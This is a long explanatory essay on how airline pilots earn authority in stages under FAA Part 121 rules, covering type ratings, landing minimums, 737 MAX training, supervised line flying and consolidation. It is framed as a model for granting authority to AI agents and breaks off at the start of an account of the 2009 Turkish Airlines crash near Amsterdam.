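# How airline pilots earn authority in steps, and what an equivalent would be for AI agents

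## How authority is divided in an airline cockpit

An airline pilot gains authority in steps. A pilot who has just passed every examination for a new aircraft still may not fly passengers in it without supervision, and a newly promoted captain must turn away from weather in which a longer-serving colleague could land. Such rules are experience gates, which withhold a permission until a person has a stated amount and kind of experience. People who deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code or changing records, with limited human direction, now face a similar problem. Somebody has to decide what an agent may do, in which circumstances, and on what evidence. The airline gates are one long-running answer to that kind of question, but understanding them requires knowing how two pilots, an airline and a regulator share authority over a single flight.

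In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates scheduled airlines and other large air carriers under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations. *Part 121—Operating Requirements*, published in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, covers the carrier, its employees and everyone on board its aircraft.

### Captain and first officer

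At least two pilots fly every Part 121 aircraft. Federal rules require the airline to designate one as pilot in command and the other as second in command (GPO, 2010). Passengers know them as the captain and the first officer.

Yodice, in *Who's really in charge?*, quotes the federal definition of a pilot in command as the person who has final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight, has been designated pilot in command before or during the flight, and holds the ratings the aircraft requires. The ratings are therefore necessary for command but do not confer it. An airline can put two experienced captains in one cockpit, and only the one it has designated is in command that day. According to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, even a Boeing 747 with a certificated pilot in every seat would have only one pilot in command. Angle of Attack's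 *Second in command* reproduces the much thinner definition of the other role, which is simply a pilot designated as second in command during flight time.

The eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* gives the captain command of the aircraft and crew during flight time, with full authority over the other crew members and their duties, even if the captain lacks the certificates to do those duties personally. Command depends on who is responsible for the flight, so the captain need not be the best person aboard at each job.

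On the ground, the captain shares some of this authority with a dispatcher, an airline employee who plans flights and follows their progress. The two are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a scheduled flight. In effect, both must agree that the flight can operate safely as planned before it leaves. If either believes it cannot, the dispatcher must cancel it or release it again on a different plan.

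In an emergency that needs an immediate decision, the captain may override nearly any restriction without anyone else's approval, including company procedures, weather minimums and regulations, as far as safety requires. The captain must keep air traffic control and the dispatch center informed, and must send the FAA a written report of any deviation within ten days of returning to home base.

### Who flies and who monitors

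The two pilots also divide the work by roles that are separate from their ranks as captain and first officer. At any moment, one is the pilot flying, who handles the controls or directs the autopilot, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who typically runs checklists, works the radio, calls out altitudes and watches for mistakes. Each airline sets the exact monitoring duties in its manual, and the eCFR requires each pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry them out.

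Either pilot can fly while the other monitors. The captain may let any qualified pilot of the airline handle the controls, and crews commonly trade roles from one flight to the next. Suppose the captain flies from Denver to Chicago, and the first officer makes the takeoff and landing on the way back while the captain monitors. The captain is in command on both flights. If the approach into Denver looks wrong, the captain can order the first officer to abandon it or take the controls, and if the landing goes badly, the captain answers for having let it continue.

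A first officer can land an aircraft without being in charge of it, because command does not pass to whoever is at the controls. This makes an apprenticeship possible in which first officers make hundreds of real landings, with passengers aboard, while the captain holds final authority.

In some situations, rank does determine who flies. AOPA's *On Instruments* (2019), a column about low-visibility flying that draws on an informal poll of pilots at one major airline, describes landings in near-zero visibility in which the captain flies and the first officer runs the checklists and makes the callouts. The first officer may still be fully able to land the aircraft in clear weather.

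### Certificates and assignments

The FAA issues certificates and ratings to individuals, who keep them when they change employers. Both pilots on a Part 121 flight need an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of American pilot certificate. Both also need a type rating, an entry on the certificate that permits them to serve on one type of aircraft. A first officer's certificate is allowed to carry some restrictions that a captain's cannot. Otherwise the two pilots can hold much the same credentials, and they differ in their experience and in the roles the airline assigns them.

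The airline makes that decision, but not freely. It trains its pilots under a program that it designs and the FAA approves in two stages. Under the eCFR's *Subpart N—Training Program*, the airline first submits an outline, and the FAA grants initial approval if the outline complies with the rules. The airline then trains people under the program while the FAA evaluates how well it works. The FAA grants final approval only once the airline has shown that the people who complete the training are adequately trained for their duties. The FAA can also demand changes later.

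One small provision ties permission closely to results. A pilot who progresses well, earns an instructor's recommendation and passes the flight check may skip the remaining scheduled hours of flight training. But if the FAA finds that pilots failed 20 percent of such checks at a training base over the previous six months, the airline can't use this option at that base until the FAA finds that training there has improved.

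Check pilots do much of the assessing. They are experienced airline pilots whom the FAA approves to supervise and assess others. They usually work for the airline themselves, so the FAA relies on the airline's employees to judge their colleagues. Each check pilot certifies by name that the pilot they assessed is proficient, and the certification goes into that pilot's record.

Part 121 sets conditions on both the airline and the pilot. Its standard wording is "No certificate holder may use any person nor may any person serve" in a position without the stated qualification. The certificate holder is the airline, so an airline that rosters an unqualified pilot breaks the rule, and so does the pilot who accepts the trip.

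The FAA also issues each airline a document called its operations specifications, which lists the routes the airline may fly and the limits on flying them, including the worst weather in which its crews may land. A pilot who changes airlines may therefore be allowed to land in worse weather than before, or restricted to better weather, while holding the same certificate.

### Landing minimums

Several of the gates turn on how far a pilot can see, so one landing is worth following closely.

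When cloud or fog hides the runway, the crew flies an instrument approach, which is a published path with set altitudes. Radio or satellite guidance brings the aircraft along this path to a point where a pilot can finish the landing by eye. The standard precision approach uses the instrument landing system, in which one radio signal shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centerline and another shows whether it is above or below the correct slope. AOPA gives the usual minimums for the basic form, Category I, as a height of 200 feet and a visibility of half a mile.

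Those two figures, the landing minimums, are the lowest height to which a pilot may descend without seeing the runway environment and the lowest visibility in which the pilot may fly the approach. The 200 feet is the decision height, measured above the ground near the start of the runway. The decision altitude is the same point measured from sea level, so at an airport 600 feet up it would be 800 feet. Approaches without guidance on the vertical slope have a minimum descent altitude instead. The pilot may descend to that altitude and fly level while looking for the runway, but may go no lower until the runway environment is in sight. On a precision approach, the aircraft is still descending when it reaches the decision height, so the pilot must decide immediately whether to continue.

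Weather reports give visibility in miles. At many larger airports, instruments beside the runway also measure how far a pilot can expect to see along it. This distance is called the runway visual range and is given in feet. The conversion table in the eCFR's *§ 91.175 Takeoff and landing under IFR* (instrument flight rules) equates a runway visual range of 2,400 feet with half a mile of visibility, and 4,000 feet with three quarters of a mile.

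The pilot may continue below 200 feet on this approach only if three conditions hold at once. The aircraft must be in a position to land in the proper zone near the start of the runway, using a normal descent and normal maneuvers. The visibility from the cockpit must be at least the half mile that the approach prescribes. The pilot must also be able to see and identify at least one item from a list that includes the approach lights, the threshold (where the landing surface begins), the runway markings and the runway lights.

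Approach lights are on the list because a pilot at 200 feet may not yet be able to see the runway. On a typical three-degree slope, the aircraft is still about 2,900 feet short of the threshold at that height, and the minimum visibility of half a mile is 2,640 feet. A pilot with exactly that visibility will probably see only the approach lights, which stand on the ground before the runway. The lights alone permit a descent only to 100 feet. To go lower, the pilot must also see either the red bars that some lighting systems include or another item on the list. At 100 feet, the threshold is less than 1,000 feet ahead and should be in plain view. At 140 knots, the descent from 200 feet to the ground takes about 16 seconds.

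If any of the three conditions is missing at the decision height, the pilot must go around at once, which means adding power, climbing away and following the published missed approach procedure. The duty continues until touchdown, so a pilot who sees the lights at 200 feet but loses them in fog at 80 must also go around. Older FAA guidance also calls for a go-around when the pilot judges that a safe landing is not possible or when a controller orders one.

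Much of this depends on the pilot's own judgment, because the visibility that counts for landing is what the pilot sees through the windshield, and no instrument can determine that at 200 feet. AVweb's *Going Below Minimums*, a guide for pilots, warns that the reported visibility may be inaccurate or out of date and suggests judging the distance from the length of approach lighting in view.

A crew's decision height is the highest of three limits: the one published for the approach, the one the aircraft's equipment allows, and the one prescribed for the pilot in command. If the approach allows 200 feet and the captain's limit is 300, the crew must decide at 300. The captain's limit applies even when the first officer is flying, because it depends on who is in command.

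Minimums can also go down. Category II approaches typically allow a descent to 100 feet with about a quarter of a mile of visibility, and Category III approaches go lower. According to AOPA, for Category II the airport needs extra lighting and standby power that takes over within a second, the aircraft needs duplicate receivers or an equivalent, and the pilot needs separate training and testing.

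### Limits on the task, the conditions and the company

Some requirements limit which tasks a pilot may perform. For example, a pilot without a type rating for the Boeing 737 cannot serve at the controls of one on an airline flight, even in good weather or with a highly experienced colleague in the other seat.

Other rules limit the conditions, so that a pilot may do a job except in stated circumstances. Landing minimums work this way, and so does a rule for long flights, on which a captain may leave the seat to rest. The eCFR allows a first officer who has qualified as pilot in command for the cruise to take over, even without having completed a captain's supervised flights or annual check on the line. This authority lasts only for the cruise, which is the quietest part of the trip.

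Some limits on a pilot's authority concern who else must be present. For example, a pilot new to an aircraft type may carry passengers from the first day of line flying (ordinary scheduled flights), as long as a check pilot supervises.

A single rule can combine these limits. Some airports require special qualification, often because of surrounding mountains. Under the eCFR, a captain may fly to one only if either pilot has landed and taken off there in the past twelve months, or if the captain has studied the airport through approved pictures. This requirement does not apply when the cloud is high enough and visibility is at least three miles.

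The difference matters because the limits can be applied at different times. A scheduler can check ratings and crew combinations weeks ahead, but nobody knows how much fog there will be at the destination until the day of the flight, and the pilots make the final judgment about it seconds before landing.

The gates below are listed in the order a pilot usually meets them at an American jet airline. The figures come from the eCFR, with those in the last row from its *§ 121.652 Landing weather minimums*.

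| Gate | Main requirement | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Type rating | Training and a practical test on the aircraft type | Task |
| Supervised line flying | 25 hours with a check pilot, for a pilot new to jets in that role | Company |
| Consolidation | 100 line hours within 120 days of qualifying, supervised hours included | Task |
| Pairing limits | One pilot has 75 line hours on the type; the captain makes takeoffs and landings in poor conditions until the first officer has 100 | Company and conditions |
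| Captaincy | 1,000 hours, usually as an airline first officer, plus command training | Task |
| Higher weather minimums | An extra 100 feet and half a mile until the captain has 100 hours in command of the type | Conditions |

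## Type ratings: permission for one kind of aircraft, and how it lapses

Most private pilots in the United States never need a type rating, because their ordinary certificate covers small propeller airplanes as a class. Federal rules require a type rating to command any jet airplane or any airplane with a maximum takeoff weight above 12,500 pounds, and the FAA can require one for others. On airline flights, both pilots need a type rating. The Part 121 rule in CustomsMobile's *Title 14*, an online copy of the federal aviation regulations, requires the first officer to hold a full type rating, not the second-in-command type rating that copilots can use in some other flying.

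Much of what an airline pilot knows applies to one type of aircraft: its takeoff and landing speeds, how its systems fail, and what to do first when they do. A pilot who moves from an Airbus to a Boeing keeps the general skill but has to learn these things again.

### From the classroom to the test

Pilots take initial training if they have never served in the same role on another airline jet. Otherwise, they take transition training, which covers fewer general subjects. For jets, the eCFR sets a minimum of 120 scheduled hours of initial ground instruction, or 110 for pilots who have completed a separate course for the airline transport pilot certificate, though the FAA can approve fewer. Pilots study the aircraft's engines and systems, its performance and limits, and each normal and emergency procedure.

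Flight training comes next, mostly in a full flight simulator, which is a replica cockpit on a moving platform with a computer-generated view outside. The FAA grades these simulators from Level A to Level D, with D the most realistic. Under the rules, initial jet training includes 20 hours in the real aircraft for a captain and 10 for a first officer, unless the airline uses an approved simulator course. In that case, the pilot must practice every required maneuver the simulator can reproduce and then pass a check.

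Pilots must practice full stalls, recoveries from extreme attitudes and encounters with windshear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) in a simulator, because these would be hard to rehearse safely in the air. The FAA approves each simulator for a particular airline's program, aircraft variant and set of maneuvers. If a modification changes how the aircraft performs, the owner must update the simulator to match.

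In the practical test, an examiner questions the pilot about the aircraft and then watches the pilot fly a published list of maneuvers, usually in a simulator. The maneuvers include an engine failure during takeoff, recovery from an approaching stall, and instrument approaches, at least one with an engine out.

The list has deliberate gaps. In the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) on the Boeing 737, a board of FAA specialists sets out how pilots of that aircraft should be trained and tested. The board excused candidates from landing with the flaps (the wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly) retracted, because it considered a complete flap failure extremely remote on the 737. Candidates land with the flaps partly extended instead. The board also assumed that pilots arrive with relevant experience, such as time in other jets or in the military, and noted that those without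 it may need extra training.

So the test covers only part of the job, and the regulator relies on the pilot's background for some of the rest. The examiner also watches the pilot for only a few hours, during maneuvers the pilot has rehearsed and expects. This is good evidence that the pilot can handle an engine failure on takeoff, but much weaker evidence about whether the pilot will notice a small mistake at the end of a long day.

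### The first flight in the real aircraft

A pilot can earn a type rating without having flown the real aircraft, because an approved simulator can replace it in both training and testing. According to the rule as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the supervised hours that follow must come from actual airline operations, with narrow exceptions for aircraft new to the airline. A pilot's first landing in the aircraft may therefore be with passengers aboard.

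Crews inspect the outside of an aircraft before flight. A pilot can pass this part of the check using approved pictures, and may therefore not have walked around a real one. A pilot who uses pictures must carry out at least one complete inspection of a real parked aircraft, in front of a check pilot, before the supervised hours end. Newly hired pilots must also ride in the cockpit's observer seat, wearing a headset, on at least two of the airline's flights before supervised flying begins.

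This arrangement seems reasonable to me only because of what comes after it.

 

A simulator can present an engine fire on demand, but it poorly reproduces a busy airport where a controller changes the runway late, or a gusty crosswind with a colleague whose habits the pilot doesn't know. Supervising pilots have to catch problems in those situations during line flying, when the period for completing the 100 hours of consolidation has already begun.

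### When a changed aircraft needs new training

The B-737 type rating covers very different aircraft, including the 737-100 of the 1960s, the 737 Next Generation (737NG) and the 737 MAX. Pilots who move between variants take differences training where the FAA finds it necessary, but they do not need a new rating or have to repeat the supervised hours. Their landings in one variant also keep them current in the other. The FAA's definition of a type therefore determines how much of the sequence a pilot has to repeat when changing aircraft.

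For the 737, Boeing proposes a table of design differences, and the FAA board evaluates and validates it. Each row shows whether the difference affects flight characteristics or procedures, and what level of training it needs:

- Level A is self-study, such as reading a bulletin.
- Level B is a presentation, a class or a computer tutorial, for systems that work in similar ways.
- Level C uses a device that reproduces individual systems.
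- Level D uses a device that reproduces flight maneuvers in real time.
- Level E uses a Level C or D full flight simulator or the aircraft itself, usually because the two variants handle differently.

The highest level in any row becomes the minimum for the pair. For example, pilots moving from the original 737 to the 737NG need Level D, while a change of winglets requires only Level A.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

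The MAX was a severe test of this method. Its engines differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS can lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

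The FAA board compared the MAX with the 737-800, a 737NG model, in the summer of 2016. It settled on Level B training for pilots moving to the MAX, so they could qualify with a computer course and no simulator session. The required training did not cover MCAS.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed after takeoff from Jakarta, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), a notice to its inspectors, explains the fault that flight recorder data showed. If a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, and the crew could have difficulty controlling the aircraft.

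Even then, the FAA did not immediately call for simulator training. In March 2019 its board compared the handling of the two aircraft again and confirmed the 2016 result. It also judged a planned software revision equivalent to the existing version for handling and pilot training. AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* reported that the resulting draft added MCAS to ground training but required no simulator session on it.

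The answer changed in 2020, after the FAA and the Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators evaluated further revised software, new checklists and proposed training. They concluded that every pilot needed ground training and time in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX. The FAA explained in a safety alert that this was to ensure each pilot was adequately trained and qualified on the new procedures.

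Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training Requirements* (2020) counted five simulator scenarios in the October draft, and the final FAA report has five as well:

- Each pilot sees MCAS activate during a stall or an approaching stall, and recovers.
- Each pilot deals with a runaway stabilizer, which keeps moving without being commanded, and adjusts it by hand.
- Each pilot uses the manual stabilizer control during an approach, a go-around and a level-off.
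- One pilot flies to a landing after a monitor that compares the flight control computers has activated.
- One pilot handles a false sensor reading that begins during takeoff and makes the airspeed unreliable, including a go-around.

Most of these exercises concern failures or manual control, yet the 2020 table of differences still lists MCAS as a Level B item that changes neither flight characteristics nor procedures. The simulator requirement is in a separate appendix, and the board marked the overall entry with an E and an asterisk so that airlines would notice it. Comparing the two designs row by row had not been enough to show what pilots needed to practice. The MAX handled like its predecessor partly because of software, so the similarity depended on that software and its sensors working properly.

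The regulators also added simulator training for 737NG pilots, since the two aircraft have similar warning, airspeed and stabilizer systems. The FAA told simulator owners to install updated software and check that the manual stabilizer wheel took the right amount of force to turn. If a simulator failed that check, its owner could not use it to teach pilots to turn the wheel by hand.

The FAA changed the MAX's software, checklists and training together, so it is hard to tell from the aircraft's later record how much the new training contributes to safety.

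### How permission lapses

A type rating stays on a pilot's certificate after the pilot stops flying the aircraft, but permission to use it on airline flights can lapse within three months. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires both pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type during the previous 90 days. Landings in an approved simulator count. A pilot who landed on March 1, 10 and 20 and has not flown the type since keeps the permission until May 30.

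A pilot whose authority has lapsed must do more to regain it than to keep it current. The pilot must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, in the aircraft or a simulator. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. One landing must follow an instrument landing system (ILS) approach to the lowest ILS minimums the airline is authorized to use, and one must end in a full stop. The check pilot can ask for more before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

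Three landings are a minimal requirement, and a pilot could make all of them in good weather, so airlines must also check their pilots periodically. In a proficiency check, a pilot flies a set of maneuvers, usually in a simulator, including emergencies that are unlikely to happen on an ordinary flight. The person giving the check may train the pilot further on a failed maneuver and let them repeat it, but a pilot who still fails may not fly for the airline until passing a full check. Captains also take a line check, in which a check pilot watches them do the job on at least one flight over a typical route. This covers ordinary work that the set of maneuvers leaves out.

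### Relief during the pandemic

The FAA temporarily relaxed these intervals in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Training centers had closed and airlines had cut flights, so many pilots could not attend their checks or make enough landings. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18511A* (2020), issued that May, gave pilots two extra months to make their three landings and up to three months after the due month to complete most checks. The trade group Airlines for America had asked for the extension to cover requirements due through September. The FAA covered only those due through July, calling a longer period premature, but extended the relief again in July.

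By autumn, flights had increased, giving pilots more chances to fly. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18511C* (2020) therefore cut the extra time for landings to one month for pilots whose deadlines fell between October and December. The table compares that relief with the normal rules.

| Requirement | Normal interval | Normal grace period | Grace period, late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three takeoffs and landings in the type | 90 days | None | 1 month |
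| Captain's proficiency check in the type | 12 months | 1 month | Not on the list of extensions |
| Captain's additional check or simulator course | 6 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| First officer's check or simulator course | 12 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Captain's line check | 12 months | 1 month | 3 months |

To use the relief, each airline had to submit a safety risk assessment and explain how it would keep the affected pilots proficient. A pilot could use the extra months only once for each check. If a check was due in April, the pilot could take it as late as July, but the next check stayed on the original schedule. A pilot who had not taken the check by the end of July had to requalify.

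The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, opposed the extension. It argued that training centers had reopened and that airlines were now using the relief to save money. It also said that safety reports showed more errors and that some airlines had applied the landing extension to the same pilots more than once. According to the union, unqualified pilots were flying passengers because scheduling software could not track the new deadlines. The FAA replied that it knew of no systemic data showing unacceptable risk, and that airlines and pilots remained responsible for compliance. The FAA was willing to extend the intervals, but the exemption gives no error rates to support either position, so there is little evidence here about whether the extension was safe.

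The FAA was less flexible about emergency drills. It had let crews use alternative methods for drills with equipment worn on or over the head, if they completed the normal drill within 12 months. The airlines asked for 24 months. In *Exemption No. 18512C* (2020), the FAA refused because the airlines had supplied no relevant data, and because crews rarely use these skills but must perform them correctly under severe time pressure. It concluded that another year without normal practice could erode those skills and create an unacceptable risk.

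## Supervised line flying under a check pilot

In the United States, a newly rated pilot's first airline flights with a check pilot count as operating experience, and pilots often call them IOE, for initial operating experience. Section 121.434 of the federal aviation regulations requires these flights. Much of the section's present form comes from the FAA's *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995), a rule that followed two accidents involving inexperienced crews. The FAA (2020) amended parts of the section in a rule on pilots' professional development.

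### Hours, flights and landings

The number of supervised hours depends on the aircraft, the pilot's role, and whether the pilot is in initial or transition training. The FAA sets these minimums:

| Pilot | Piston aircraft | Turboprop | Jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain, initial training | 15 hours | 20 hours | 25 hours |
| First officer, initial training | 15 hours | 20 hours | 25 hours |
| Captain, transition training | 10 hours | 12 hours | 25 hours |
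| First officer, transition training | 10 hours | 12 hours | 15 hours |

Under the FAA's 2020 text, captains whose transition training includes a simulator course must fly the hours required for initial training instead. Almost all Part 121 airlines were already using simulators by 1995, so few captains can use the 10-hour and 12-hour figures.

Supervised hours count only in the aircraft type and role the pilot is qualifying for. A first officer who has flown the 737 for years must still fly supervised hours as a captain after promotion.

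On long routes, a pilot can log 25 hours with very few landings, so the FAA also requires at least four operating cycles, each a complete flight from takeoff to landing. The trainee must be the pilot flying on at least two of them. On 12-hour flights, a trainee would pass 25 hours during the third flight but would still need a fourth, finishing with 48 hours.

Short routes have the opposite problem, since a pilot may make many landings in a few hours. After the four required flights, the FAA lets some pilots substitute each additional takeoff and landing for one hour, up to half the total. On jets, only captains in transition training have this option. After 15 one-hour trips, such a captain has 15 hours and 11 additional landings. Those landings cut the requirement from 25 hours to 14, so the captain has met it.

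United Airlines wanted the same option for more jet pilots, but the FAA refused. It argued that new captains needed time with the automated equipment in modern aircraft, and that first officers had taken on more duties in two-person cockpits.

Automation was also a reason the FAA raised the requirement from 15 hours to 25 for captains moving between jets. The FAA expected about 3,100 captains to make such a move in 1994. Each would need ten more hours with a check pilot who earned $127 an hour, for a total of roughly $4 million that year. After savings from landings, the extra hours made up about $41 million of the $45 million the FAA expected the entire 1995 rule to cost over ten years.

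### Who is in command

A trainee captain does the captain's job on these flights without legally being the captain. Under FAA rules, the check pilot is the pilot in command and must sit at one of the two pilot stations. The check pilot may therefore correct the trainee, take the controls or order a go-around at any moment, with a captain's full authority.

The one exception is for captains who are changing aircraft. Once such a captain has made two takeoffs and landings in the type and satisfied the check pilot that they can do the job, the check pilot may move back to the observer's seat. The check pilot is still in command there, but has to give instructions to the pilots at the controls.

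Supervising a first officer is simpler, because the check pilot can take the place of the captain who would have flown the trip. The FAA originally estimated that supervising first officers would cost $42.5 million in present value. It assumed that airlines would need their highest grade of check airman and would have to pay two displaced pilots for trips they did not fly. Before the final rule, the FAA clarified that an ordinary captain with a line check pilot's designation was enough. Airlines had many more of these captains and paid them nothing extra for the designation. The FAA did not calculate a new figure but expected the cost to be far smaller.

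The 1995 rule also added the word "satisfactorily" to the requirement that a pilot complete the operating experience, so the hours are a minimum. A trainee who reaches 25 hours and still mishandles the descent has not met the requirement, and the check pilot should not sign. By signing, the check pilot vouches that the trainee can do the job without a supervisor.

### Watching and doing

Before 1995, a new first officer could meet the requirement either by doing the job under a check pilot or by watching from elsewhere on the flight deck while another first officer did it. A pilot could therefore reach their first unsupervised flight having flown the real aircraft very little or not at all.

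The FAA removed this option. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, had recommended the change after one of the accidents that led to the rule. Both commenters on the proposal supported the change. They said that crediting passive observation was ineffective and that new first officers should start using their skills right after training. An observer can follow every callout without deciding when to reduce power or how to correct for a gust, so a check pilot learns little about the observer's own flying.

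The 2020 rule brought observation back as preparation for the supervised hours by requiring new hires to watch two flights from the observer's seat. The FAA applies this to everyone who has not worked for the airline before and who began its introductory training on or after April 27, 2022, including veteran captains from other carriers. The purpose is to show new pilots how the airline works.

Commenters supported the idea but wanted changes. The NTSB wanted more than two flights and thought the FAA should consider a minimum level of experience for the crew under observation. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted pilots to observe the type of aircraft they would later fly. The FAA rejected all of these suggestions. It argued that pilots could observe any crew on any aircraft type, because every crew at the airline had met the same standards and should follow the same procedures. That is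 reasonable if the aim is to introduce company routine, but it depends on crews following the procedures, and the FAA was issuing the rule partly because some pilots did not.

Operators of aircraft without an observer's seat can apply for a deviation of up to 12 months if they propose another way to achieve the same aim.

### The inspector's flight

Because check pilots usually judge their own colleagues, an FAA inspector must also watch each new captain on at least one flight, including a takeoff and a landing, before the supervised hours end. This applies to captains in initial training and first officers moving up to captain, but not to captains who are only changing aircraft.

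In 1995, the FAA extended the requirement from airlines that trained pilots in simulators to all airlines, which made little practical difference because nearly all of them already used simulators. The FAA gave three purposes for the flight: to observe the captain before he or she flew unsupervised, to check that the airline's training worked, and to assess its check pilots.

Airlines and their trade groups objected on several grounds:

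- The inspection had begun as a test of simulator training. Simulators had since produced tens of thousands of successful pilots, so two commenters thought the FAA should drop the requirement.
- The FAA had too few qualified inspectors. Airlines already waited for one to become available, and a new captain could not work unsupervised in the meantime.
- The inspector might not be qualified on the aircraft, and might come along on the captain's very first trip.

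Three commenters, including American Airlines, asked the FAA to accept approved examiners when no inspector was free. The FAA replied that this would defeat the purpose of the observation.

The FAA later exempted some airlines from this requirement. *Petitions for Exemption; Dispositions of Petitions Issued* (2002) lists exemptions that let Northwest Airlines and Air Wisconsin use a check airman in place of the inspector. The general requirement stayed in the regulation, and the 2020 amendment repeats it.

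The exemptions weakened oversight of the airlines' check pilots. One flight gives an inspector little evidence about a captain, who knows the inspector is watching and will be on best behavior. But an inspector who watches dozens of new captains at an airline can notice that its check pilots are signing people off too early. Another check pilot from the same airline is less likely to notice this or report it.

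### Consolidation

A second problem is that new pilots may fly little once they finish the supervised hours and join the ordinary roster. Airline pilots bid for their schedules in order of seniority, so the most senior get the trips they want and newcomers often go on reserve, which means waiting to replace somebody who is sick or delayed. The FAA found that new pilots could wait days or weeks for an assignment on an aircraft they had just learned to fly.

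The consolidation rule requires a pilot to fly 100 line hours within 120 days. Only flying under Part 121 counts. Supervised hours count toward the total, so a pilot who has completed 25 of them has 75 left to fly.

The 120 days begin when the pilot passes a proficiency check or any part of the flying portion of the practical test. A regional airlines' association complained that this made the period start at different times for different pilots. The FAA kept the rule because it gave airlines a reason to finish a pilot's training quickly.

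A pilot who passes on March 1 has until June 29. The airline can extend this to July 29, which is day 150, if the pilot completes refresher training by day 120 or if a check pilot watches them on a supervised flight and determines that they are still proficient.

A pilot who flies another of the airline's aircraft types before reaching 100 hours on the new one must also complete refresher training before going back to it. The FAA leaves the length of the training to the airline's approved program, since it depends on how long the gap was and what the pilot has forgotten. The FAA suggested concentrating on procedures such as programming the flight computer, and on critical skills such as an approach with one engine out.

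First officers who have consolidated on a type do not have to repeat the 100 hours when they become captains on it. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that the two jobs require different skills and that a pilot might have flown another type in between. The FAA considered the earlier experience and the new supervised hours sufficient.

The FAA can also relax the requirement for an airline that has no consolidated pilots yet, is introducing a new aircraft type, or is opening a base where pilots must learn different aircraft.

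#### Why 100 hours and 120 days

The FAA took both numbers from a committee of government and industry representatives. It reasoned that pilots who do not soon use new skills may lose them. That is plausible, and the accidents behind the rule involved first officers who had recently gone weeks without flying. But the FAA cited no measurements of how fast airline skills fade, so the evidence supports early practice more strongly than it supports these exact numbers.

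Some airlines wanted the 100-hour requirement cut to 75 hours, to match the limit that the same rule set for pairing pilots. United and the Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, wanted landings on short routes to count toward the requirement. The FAA refused to let landings replace any of the hours.

Alaska Airlines made a more basic objection, that no time limit was necessary as long as check pilots kept finding the pilot proficient. A limit on days is a crude substitute for a test of skill, but a check can only show that a pilot still has a skill on the day, and the FAA wanted pilots to improve through practice. An airline that relied on repeated checks could keep a new pilot on reserve for months and still send them out after each check, having done hardly any real flying in that time.

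The FAA and some airlines also disagreed about how hard the requirement would be to meet. The FAA calculated that pilots flew about 75 hours a month, so 90 percent should finish within 120 days and everyone within 150. Horizon Air expected up to 20 percent of its pilots to miss the deadline. Alaska Airlines warned that new pilots would displace senior ones, whose unions might demand compensation. The pilots' association thought airlines could avoid most of these problems by giving new pilots regular schedules instead of putting them on reserve.

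#### A refused signature

An airline can easily treat the 30-day extension as paperwork rather than a judgment. In 2018 John Vyhnalek, a 737 captain and check pilot, wrote to the FAA's lawyers about a case that he presented partly as a hypothetical. He had supervised a first officer, checked him, and flown with him once more a few days later. The first officer then had a family emergency and was off duty for several weeks. More than two months after their last flight, the airline asked Vyhnalek to sign the extension based on what he had seen during the supervised hours. He refused because he did not know whether the first officer was still proficient.

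According to Vyhnalek, the airline treated these early signatures as standard practice, and its FAA inspector had told it to sign early in some cases. This let a check pilot certify on day 31 that a pilot would still be proficient on day 120.

The FAA's *Request for legal interpretation of consolidation of knowledge and skills* (2018) supported him. The check pilot must watch the pilot near the end of the 120 days, because no one can judge earlier what the pilot has retained. Under the same interpretation, a pilot who has only 80 hours when the period ends goes back to zero and must qualify again, and can't just fly the remaining 20 hours.

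Vyhnalek's letter is only one pilot's account of one airline, but neither the company nor its local inspector stopped the practice he described. It reached the FAA's lawyers because a check pilot took his signature seriously.

### Line flying under supervision in Europe

European airlines call the same stage line flying under supervision (LIFUS) and commonly count it in sectors. A sector is one flight, from takeoff to landing.

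Turkish Airlines, which followed the European rules of the time, had trainees fly 40 supervised flights, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). On the first 20, a third pilot, called a safety pilot, sat in the observer's seat and watched for anything the other two missed. The trainee then had a progress check and flew the remaining 20 without the safety pilot. The Turkish aviation authority had approved the program.

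A Turkish Airlines trainee makes 40 supervised flights, ten times the American minimum of four. The difference is smaller on short routes, because American trainees must also complete a minimum number of hours. At two hours a flight, an American trainee new to jets would need 13 flights. The American rule also does not require a third pilot.

The FAA found the European requirements similar to its 1995 rule but less specific. They were stricter on at least one point. A pilot who had started a course on a new aircraft could not fly another type until the course ended, but an American pilot could do so during consolidation and take refresher training afterward.

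Two fatal accidents on supervised flights show how this kind of supervision can fail, but not how often, because when a check pilot catches a mistake in time, there is no accident to investigate.

### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometers short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

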